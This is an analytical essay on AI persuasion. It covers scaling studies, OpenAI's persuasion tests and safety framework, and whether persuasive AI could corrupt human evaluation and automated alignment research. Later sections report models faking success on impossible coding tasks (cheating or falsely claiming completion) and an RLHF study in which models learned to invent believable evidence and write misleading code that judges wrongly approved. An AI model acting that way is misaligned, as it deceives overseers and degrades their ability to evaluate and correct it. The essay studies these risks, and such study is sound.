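The campaign has to assign voters to groups at random after they reply to its text. Detecting a 4-point difference with 80 per cent probability then takes about 2,450 voters in each group, and one firm held 35,000 conversations in a single election season. If the campaign instead chose at random whom to text, almost everyone texted would ignore the message, so the average effect would fall to about 0.05 points and detecting it would take roughly 16 million people in each group. For slanted chatbots, researchers could repeat Kalla's experiment and randomly vary how often the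 chatbot brought up the policy. If people who heard about it every day changed their views no more than those who heard about it once a month, too few conversations would be unlikely to explain the small effect.

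## What persuasion trends show and how far they can be extended

Even if AI persuades few people outside experiments today, later models might persuade more. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and their co-authors ran two large studies of what makes one model more persuasive than another. One compared models of different sizes, using single written messages. The other used conversations, and also compared different ways of training and instructing the models. These studies are the best evidence on how AI persuasion might improve, but both compared many models at about the same time. Any forecast based on them therefore assumes that future models will differ from today's in the same way that today's large models differ from small ones.

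### Model size and single messages

For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. They measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Twenty-two of the models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers trained these on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions so that only the underlying models differed. The developers of the other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, keep the models' sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

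Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policies, such as letting convicted felons vote. Participants read one message or none, then rated their agreement with the policy. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, shifted agreement by 5.8 points.

The effect grew by 1.26 points (interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Returns to size therefore diminish, because each further 2.9 points requires a model ten times larger.

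Even that line probably overstates what the largest models gain from their size. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than human-written messages. The researchers called the straight line a scaling law in their 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*. For the final version, they also tried several curves, and the best fit was a log-logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a maximum. On this curve, the gain in persuasiveness over a model with 300 billion parameters would be less than 1 point at 3 trillion parameters and 1.25 points at 30 trillion. On a power law, which keeps climbing, the gain would be as much as 5 points.

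The data only weakly favour the flatter curve. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the straight line and 1.51 for the power law. The case for flattening is stronger if GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have about 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest.

A plausible explanation for this is that small models were unpersuasive mainly because they couldn't write a coherent argument. The researchers checked whether each message was in readable English, stayed on the subject and argued for the correct side. Models whose messages met, on average, two or fewer of these conditions persuaded nobody. Once the researchers accounted for this score, size no longer had a significant effect. The largest models already had perfect scores, so if incoherence was the main problem,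 making them larger won't help much. The researchers caution that they did not design the study to test this explanation, and something else that improves with size could be responsible.

### Larger gains from training and instructions

The conversation study appeared in *Science* in December 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). According to the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. This time they measured a model's scale by compute, the number of calculations used in pre-training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after that.

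The table compares the gains from scale with the gains from other changes, in percentage points of opinion. Intervals are in brackets.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Ten times the compute, models with identical post-training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) |
| Ten times the compute, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) |
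| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, developers' models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The two versions of GPT-4o probably used the same amount of compute, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on the trend across all models, a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points. The comparison shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the versions, so they can't tell which part of post-training made the difference.

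The reward model is easier to learn from because the researchers built it themselves. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

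This partly answers the sceptics' objection that models can't learn persuasion quickly because measuring it is slow and expensive. The researchers paid for their 56,283 conversations, but after that the reward model could score any number of replies without asking anyone. The reward model helped the developers' own models much less, perhaps because the replies those models drafted were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

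Scale may still matter for the most advanced models. The slope for models post-trained by their developers was close to zero, but its interval was wide enough to include the slope for models with identical post-training. Few models were in the first group, and they differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate, but the share was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. Telling the newer version to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate when given this instruction, at 56 per cent compared with 70 in one experiment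 and 72 compared with 82 in another.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The average effect would be 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such an AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average version they tested.

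False claims don't seem to be why these models persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 points lower). Across all the experiments, models that made more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pressed to produce many facts runs out of ones it has learned and starts to guess.

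If that is right, a developer could make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off therefore reflects how people trained and instructed these particular models, and better fact-checking during training might remove it.

### A projection from training compute

The conversation study's slope allows a rough forecast. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.7, so a year's growth is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. Multiplying this by the slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase gives a gain in persuasion of 1.1 points a year, with a range of 0.7 to 1.5 points based on the interval around the slope.

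This assumes the line stays straight. If the slope instead starts at 1.59 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the total gain after n tenfold increases is 2.29 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which always stays below 2.3 points. The halving is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated how fast the slope falls in conversations.

| Years of fivefold growth | Total growth in compute | Gain on a straight line | Gain on the flattening curve |
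|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 125 times | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 3,125 times | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |

The two forecasts differ by 0.2 points after one year, far too little for most experiments to detect, and by 3.5 points after five years. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a straight line with a flexible curve in the conversation data and preferred the line because the curve did not predict significantly better. That supports using the line within the range they tested, but the curve that best fit the single-message data flattened at the largest sizes.

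Neither forecast suggests a sudden leap. Even on the straight-line forecast, adding 10 points to the average effect would take nine years and nearly two million times as much compute.

Compute has also become a worse guide to how advanced a model is. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Developers had found post-training techniques, used in "reasoning" models, that could match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas compute growing fivefold each year would have reached about 56 times. The straight-line trend adds 0.8 points for three times the compute and 2.8 points for 56 times. A forecast can therefore depend more on whether it follows the largest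 models or the best ones than on the shape of the curve.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It thought post-training compute was growing too fast to continue at that rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If training compute starts growing quickly again, the forecast of 1.1 points a year becomes a more reasonable estimate of what scale contributes.

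A forecast based on compute would still leave out post-training, which produced the largest gain in the conversation study. Forecasters can't extend that gain in the same way, because changes in method can't be measured on a scale as compute can. In less than eight months, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added as much persuasiveness as the straight line predicts for three years of growth in compute. The next update might add 4 points or nothing. A developer might also make a model less persuasive on purpose.

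### Changed tasks and bounded scales

Comparing results from different years avoids relying on compute, but experimenters rarely repeat the same test. In early 2025, the newer GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points on British participants. In the later experiments against human experts, AI averaged 12.9 points. An increase of 1.1 points in about a year would match the straight-line forecast exactly. However, the later experiments used different policies and told every model to rely on information, while the 2025 figure averages over eight strategies. If we start instead from the 15.9 points estimated for the most persuasive combination in 2025, AI appears to have become 3 points less persuasive.

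Switching from messages to conversations can also create an apparent trend. A message from an average-sized model moved opinion by 5.8 points in the 2024 study, and conversations moved it by 9 or 10 points in the 2025 study, but part of the difference comes from the format, and it is uncertain how much. The conversation study found that conversations were much more persuasive than messages, whereas *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

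Opinion scales also have an upper limit, and progress will probably slow long before reaching it because the people who remain unconvinced are the hardest to persuade. If the curve flattens near the top of the scale, the cause might be the scale's limit more than the persuader's ability. At effects of 10 to 15 points, the limit is probably a minor problem for the average effect, but it matters more for people who already mostly agree.

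### OpenAI's persuasion tests

OpenAI's tests had a more serious version of this problem. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI collected posts from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, along with persuasive replies people had written. Models replied to the same posts. Human evaluators graded the persuasiveness of each reply from 1 to 5, without knowing whether it would have changed the original poster's mind. OpenAI reported a percentile, the probability that a random model reply scored higher than a random human reply.

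Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* puts the 2022 version of ChatGPT at the 38th percentile for persuasiveness, o1-mini in September 2024 at the 77th and the full o1 model in the high 80s. The scores rose by roughly 25 percentile points a year, a rate that cannot continue because it would take them past the 100th percentile by the middle of 2025. A percentile measures how often the model wins, so it has to level off as the model approaches winning every time, even if its arguments keep improving.

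A high percentile here also doesn't imply a large effect on opinion. If every reply on the forum moved readers by between 1 and 2 points, a model that always moved them by 2.1 would be at the 100th percentile but would barely change anyone's mind. OpenAI said a score above the 95th percentile would be clear superhuman performance, and that none of its models had reached it. This is a far lower bar than the one in its 2023 framework, which required a model to persuade almost anyone.

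Another test in the system card suggests that better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. People compared short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive one. The version of o1 without safety training won 47 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, although o1 did much better than GPT-4o on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. This is some evidence that persuasion and other intellectual skills can improve separately, but here the other skills improved first, which is the opposite of what Altman predicted.

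### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety rules since 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stopped requiring tests like these before a release when OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025. It now tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, an ability must create a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for the harm to happen. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or irreparable.

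OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or covering it under its other rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument entirely unpersuasive.

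Experimenters can measure persuasion more directly than a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, so difficulty of measurement is unlikely to be the reason for leaving persuasion out. A better reason is the requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable, because public opinion usually changes gradually and other people have time to argue back. This reasoning applies better to voters than to people who approve AI systems, since one mistaken approval could quickly have consequences that nobody can undo.

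The framework covers part of that second danger in a secondary list of abilities for further research, one of which is undermining safeguards, including through deception. But persuasion itself is not on that list either, so a model could become much better at honest argument without triggering anything in the framework. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among four risks that it divides into tiers, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Persuasion has therefore returned to OpenAI's published safety rules, in what looks like a narrower form.

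### Altman's forecast at each bar

Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion, and that this would happen well before it reached general intelligence. The table shows how each claim stood in late 2026.

| Bar for "superhuman" | Level | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Better than ordinary people | Met in text | On course, but the gap is unknown |
| Better than expert persuaders | Met in text conversations, untested in speech or face to face | On course, but the gap is unknown |
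| Able to move nearly anyone on nearly anything | Not met | Undecided |

AI's lead over champion debaters is good evidence for the middle row, but it doesn't establish the bottom row, because an AI could beat the best human persuaders and still leave half of a policy's opponents unconvinced. The trend studies don't suggest that AI is close to meeting this strongest standard either. That would take an average effect several times larger than any experiment has found, and forecasts based on compute project gains of at most about a point a year.

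The claim about order is harder to score because nobody knows when AI will exceed people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. It hasn't yet, which means AI reached expert-level persuasion in text before superhuman general intelligence. But Altman said "well before". If superhuman general intelligence arrives in 2027, the gap will be a year or two, and many people would say the two arrived at almost the same time. If it arrives in 2040, he will clearly have been right at the two lower bars.

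Superhuman results in mathematics weaken a common argument for his forecast, that persuasion should come early because persuaders don't need correct answers. They don't refute the forecast, because he never said that persuasion would come before every other skill.

Nobody appears to have published a probability forecast for when AI will reach any of these bars. The nearest thing is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in both single-message papers. Respondents rated large-scale manipulation of public opinion among the most concerning and plausible risks from future AI, but this judgement about danger can't be scored against an experiment. A useful forecast would give, for example, the probability that by the end of 2028 an AI speaking aloud will beat champion debaters by at least 3 points on policies the debaters choose.

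### Opinion shifts and judges' errors

How often a human judge will accept a wrong answer can't be inferred from these slopes alone, because it also depends on the judge's initial confidence in the answer. Suppose a judge accepts any answer they think is more likely right than wrong, and a persuasive explanation raises their confidence in wrong answers by 10 points. If their confidence in each wrong answer started at 45 per cent, it rises to 55 and they go from rejecting all of them to accepting all of them. If it started at 20 per cent, it rises to 30 and they still reject them all.

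Persuasion's effect on a judge's confidence in right answers also matters. A judge who becomes 10 points more confident in every answer accepts more wrong answers and more right ones, while a judge who becomes more confident only in wrong answers gets worse at telling the two apart. An experiment on housing policy can't distinguish these cases because its questions have no right answers.

The accuracy figures don't measure how many of a model's inaccurate claims readers believe. When 30 per cent of a model's claims are inaccurate, readers might reject most of the inaccurate ones or believe nearly all of them.

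## Why persuasive AI might corrupt human evaluation

Most of the sceptics' reasons for expecting little from AI persuasion are about voters, who can ignore a message, may have firm opinions already and have time to forget an argument before they vote. Few of these reasons apply to people who judge AI output, because a company pays them to read it and they often don't know beforehand which answer is right.

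### Judges and voters

Judges can also have protections that voters usually lack. A developer can hire specialists, give them several hours and let them search the web or run the code. It can mix in questions with known answers and reward judges for rating those accurately. Voters have little reason to study policy closely, because one vote almost never decides an election. Hugo Mercier accepts that people are less vigilant when their mistakes have no consequences for them, so on his account a judge with money at stake should be harder to mislead than someone filling in a survey.

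The LessWrong post *Benchmarking real work* describes human grading as a gold standard for tasks without a clear scoring rule, but adds that the time and effort it takes are often hard to find. It also reports an informal observation that models seem to do worse on tasks people grade by hand. This might mean that people are harder to satisfy than automated tests, or only that developers train models mostly on tasks a computer can score. In the second case, the observation is no evidence about how easily a model could persuade a person.

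Raters also make decisions far more often than voters do, and they can get better at spotting a model's tricks if they later learn which of their decisions were wrong. Without that feedback, they see only that the model usually seems right, and may start deferring to it.

Repetition helps the model in either case, because the developer records every rating and trains on it. A campaign learns very little from a secret ballot. The sceptics' point that persuasion is slow and expensive to measure doesn't apply to judges, because their ratings already measure it.

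### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

A good judge can be easily persuaded by someone who is right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 780 answers, 60 of which are wrong. The table shows what could happen if the model's explanations became more persuasive. The percentages are invented.

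| What the explanations do | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 30% | 780 | 7.7% |
| Raise confidence in every answer | 98% | 60% | 904 | 13.3% |
| Raise confidence in right answers only | 98% | 30% | 844 | 7.1% |
| Raise confidence in wrong answers only | 90% | 62% | 844 | 14.7% |

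Explanations that make only right answers more convincing add 64 approvals, the same number as explanations that make only wrong answers more convincing. An experimenter who counted approvals would call both kinds equally persuasive, but the first makes the approved answers slightly more reliable, while the second nearly doubles the share of them that are wrong. The experimenter therefore can't tell from average persuasion whether evaluation has got worse.

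The odds that an approved answer is wrong equal the odds before judging multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for wrong answers to the rate for right answers. At the starting point, the odds before judging are 1 to 4 and the ratio is one third, so the odds after judging are 1 to 12, or one wrong answer in every 13 approved.

If an AI raises a judge's confidence in every answer equally, a developer can repair the damage. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, represents the judge's confidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and assumes that the judge accepts every answer above some threshold. Suppose the curves are equally wide. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the centres of the curves are 1.8 standard deviations apart. Rates of 98 and 60 per cent imply the same distance.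 The judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but has become more lenient, and could return to the original rates by being stricter.

When the explanations help only wrong answers, the centres move to within 1.0 standard deviation of each other. By being stricter, the judge could still get the wrong-acceptance rate back down to 30 per cent, but would then reject about a third of the right answers, because being stricter doesn't make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

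In all three cases the developer sees approvals go up, just as they would if the model had improved. The developer needs ground truth to tell these cases from real improvement.

### Selection for convincing errors

So far the judge has seen one answer to each question, but developers often have a model write several and keep one that the judge accepts. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a question it can't solve, and each has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the judge. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent. This happens even though the judge is no easier to fool with any single answer, and neither the model nor the developer has tried to deceive anyone.

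Eight answers from one model will often contain the same mistake, so their chances of getting past the judge won't be independent. If the judge would catch the mistake in all eight or in none, the probability that at least one gets through stays at 30 per cent. The true figure will usually be between that and the figure for independent answers. A developer can't solve the problem by making the answers more alike, because variety also gives the model a good chance of finding a right one.

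Selection is most dangerous on questions near the limit of what the model can do. If seven answers in eight are wrong and the judge still accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, 70 per cent of the approved answers are wrong. When four answers in five were right, only 7.7 per cent of the answers the same judge approved were wrong. People most want an AI's help with hard questions, so a judge who did well on easy ones could create false confidence.

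Training on approval applies the same selection on a far larger scale, because it makes a model more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* reports how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, in units called nats, before this happens. Models trained to write summaries typically moved about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Choosing the best of eight answers amounts to only about 1.2 nats, and reaching 10 that way would mean choosing the best of about 60,000.

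Even a very strict judge may not be enough under that much selection. If the judge accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it will accept at least one of 60,000 independent wrong answers.

OpenAI's result is also partly reassuring, because optimizing for approval helped for quite a while before it stopped working. The work is older, though, and the summary experiments trained against a reward model that predicted people's preferences, while the true objective was what people preferred when asked directly. The decline therefore shows that the model exploited errors in the reward model, but leaves open whether it would have misled people.

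Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same distinction when he called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said it stood in for what looks good to people, and that the model being trained quickly learns to game it. Developers can reduce this gaming by building a reward model that predicts human approval more accurately. That doesn't help when people approve of wrong answers, because a more accurate reward model would learn those mistakes too.

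### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

People who expect humans to remain reliable judges of AI usually argue that checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike has defended this view first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he has worked on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he pointed out that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. If research is similar, people could supervise an AI whose work they couldn't have produced.

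His most useful evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet when different committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, and agreed to accept the most highly rated papers 94 per cent of the time. He compared this with the 70 to 80 per cent agreement among people who rate AI answers for OpenAI.

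An agreement rate of 77 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. With the same acceptance rate and 77 per cent agreement, a paper that one committee accepted would have only a 54 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. The reviewers clearly noticed something real, but two committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw. Leike claimed only that the principle holds for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

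He also listed exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them without expensive laboratory equipment, so the market is often full of products that don't contain what the label promises. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden flaw in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. If a reviewer suspects that a program is dangerous and can't safely run it, writing a new one may be easier than finding the flaw. More generally, he warned that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work.

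The main objection to Leike's principle is that training on approval changes what the AI produces. Sports fans can judge football because the players are trying to win, rather than being trained to look as if they are winning. A reader of Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting ideas that look promising to a reviewer also selects ideas that fool the reviewer. If an AI improved faster at persuasion than at research, it would increasingly find a wrong answer that convinces the reviewer before it found a right one.

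Another reader tried to show how lopsided this contest could be by supposing that 2²⁰⁰ short alignment proposals would look good to a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A randomly chosen good-looking proposal would then have a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, which is practically zero. Someone replied that the same count applies to proposals written by people, and it would be odd to conclude that nearly all convincing human research is worthless. The calculation assumes a random choice, but a researcher who is trying to be right doesn't choose at random from everything that would convince a colleague.

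Leike made a related argument that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, research by humans alone would fail too, because a person who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. This is a good reason to think people can recognise good proposals when humans write them, but a weaker one when an AI does. As a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* noted, human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking safe while being unsafe.

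The time a judge has may matter more than either side's general principle. One participant in that discussion thought that fooling people was obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation was short, but that good work quickly became easier when the evaluation was long and informed critics were looking for holes. If so, Leike's principle could hold for a three-month review of a safety claim but fail for a rater who has ten minutes. Training requires many judgements, so it will tend to use short ones.

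People in the judge's field also have to know what a good answer looks like. A sceptical reader guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise a secure method. Checking an encryption method may now be fairly quick, but only because cryptographers spent decades discovering how such methods fail. Alignment researchers have had much less time to learn how answers in their own field fail.

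Some evaluation is hard only because it is expensive. A drug trial may take years, but at the end the company usually knows whether the drug works. However, no amount of money would settle in advance whether a new line of research will turn out to be important, and more money might not even improve judgements about it. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* warns against treating all hard-to-verify tasks as one kind.

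Leike himself expects unaided evaluation to fail eventually. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that AI takes on harder tasks as it improves but people's ability to judge them stays the same, so RLHF should start to fail once the tasks are too hard for people to judge reliably. He hoped that AI assistants could help people judge harder work. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that people could still read and understand what models produce, but he reported little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, although his team had worked on them for much of 2025. Both sides therefore expect the advantage of evaluation to shrink, and disagree mainly about how much useful research AI can do first.

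### Mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made the most detailed argument that approval could become misleading without any deception, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They considered a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe, and people use the results to estimate whether the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argued that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI tried to sabotage the work. One reason is that training on human feedback removes the mistakes people notice, so those that remain are mostly ones reviewers tend to miss.

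Simple arithmetic supports that last step. Suppose a model's research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find between nine and ten of the remaining 55 errors, about 17 per cent, and miss about 45.

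Reviewers would probably conclude that the research had become five times better, since they find only a fifth as many errors. The number they miss has also fallen, though by less than a tenth, so concentrating mistakes where reviewers are weakest doesn't by itself make the approved research worse. It mainly makes reviewers overconfident. The approved research would get worse only if training also produced new subtle errors.

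Persuasive AI might corrupt human evaluation on tasks the model can't complete. If raters score a convincing false success above an honest failure, training on their ratings favours the false success. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Models therefore often fake success when real success is impossible. The tests aren't evidence that reviewers miss it, because the developers evidently caught these cases, and the researchers call many current errors relatively easy to catch.

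The argument also depends on raters making the same mistakes. If their errors were random, they would approve different wrong answers, and over many ratings no particular kind of error would be favored much. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole scientific fields have shared a mistake, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. This makes shared blind spots plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are among people who grade AI research.

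The argument also depends on the final reviewers having the same blind spots as the raters. If contractors with ten minutes each supplied the ratings and specialists then spent weeks on the result, the specialists might catch many of the flaws that training had made hard for the contractors to see. Shared blind spots become more realistic when developers train a model on the specialists' feedback, which is the obvious way to make it better at research. A developer could avoid this by keeping some reviewers' judgements out of training.

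Bowkis and colleagues also claim that AI research is optimised for approval more than human research is. Journals and employers judge human researchers' work too, but a researcher receives far fewer judgements in a career than a model can receive in training. How much more pressure the AI is under to win approval depends on its training. A model that learned only by imitating published research would be under little extra pressure, as a reader of Leike's 2022 post observed. The same would be true of a model whose code a computer had tested, provided the tests were good.

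Physicists gave up the aether because an experiment in 1887, and later Einstein's theory of relativity, went against it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on a correction like that. To find out whether a powerful system would misbehave when it could do serious harm, they would have to give it the chance to do that harm, and by then the mistake might be irreversible. This argument is convincing for the final decision to release a system, but it applies less to earlier research, because experiments on weaker models can safely expose many errors.

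Leike similarly argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. For example, one AI can put another in a tempting situation while a third grades its behavior. He calls this method very imperfect but the best available. Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely by having AI do a huge amount of the work that is easier to evaluate and using the results to help automate the rest. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can confirm the method has carried over to the harder work without some way of evaluating that work.

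Some of the other errors they describe don't require persuasion. An AI might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. AI can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. If it produced ten times as much and the reviewers worked the same hours, each piece would get a tenth of the attention, and reviewers would be more likely to miss convincing errors.

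A judge could assess each piece of research correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by counting repeated evidence as independent. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if a new system is safe as if it is dangerous, and the judge starts with even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten repeat the same evidence, the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of danger. Such repetition is more likely if one model writes all ten papers. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this would fail if one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research.

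Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without running any experiments, but they propose several. In one, an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with help from AI, tries to find them. In another, non-experts judge tasks that experts can grade reliably, so the researchers know the right answers.

Neither would directly test whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on reviewers' ratings, leave a second copy unchanged, and give both copies problems whose solutions are known but too recent for either to have learned. New reviewers would then look for errors. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about concentration, the reviewers should catch a smaller share of the errors made by the copy trained on ratings. Comparing the number of errors they missed in each copy's work would show whether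 the training had also made the approved work worse.

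## How well people tell persuasive wrong answers from right ones

Experimenters can test whether training a model on human approval produces convincing errors by using questions whose answers they know. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge each model's work from before and after RLHF, then compared those judgments with the correct answers.

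### Approval before and after training

In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on test cases they wrote. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

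Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements on the same task, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule imitated human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

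RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the judges' verdicts much more. The last two columns of the table give the figures before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
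| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures also show whether the judges merely became more lenient. Approving one more right answer lowers the error rate, and approving one more wrong answer raises it by the same amount. If correctness stays constant, the increase in wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers, is therefore half the sum of the rises in approval and error rates. For programming this gives 14.35 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to programs that did not work. With Chatbot Arena votes, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With judgements on the same task, people accepted more wrong answers (10.8 points) and fewer right ones (4.8 points), so those judges had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

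The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and kept its argument consistent, whereas the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the official tests. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

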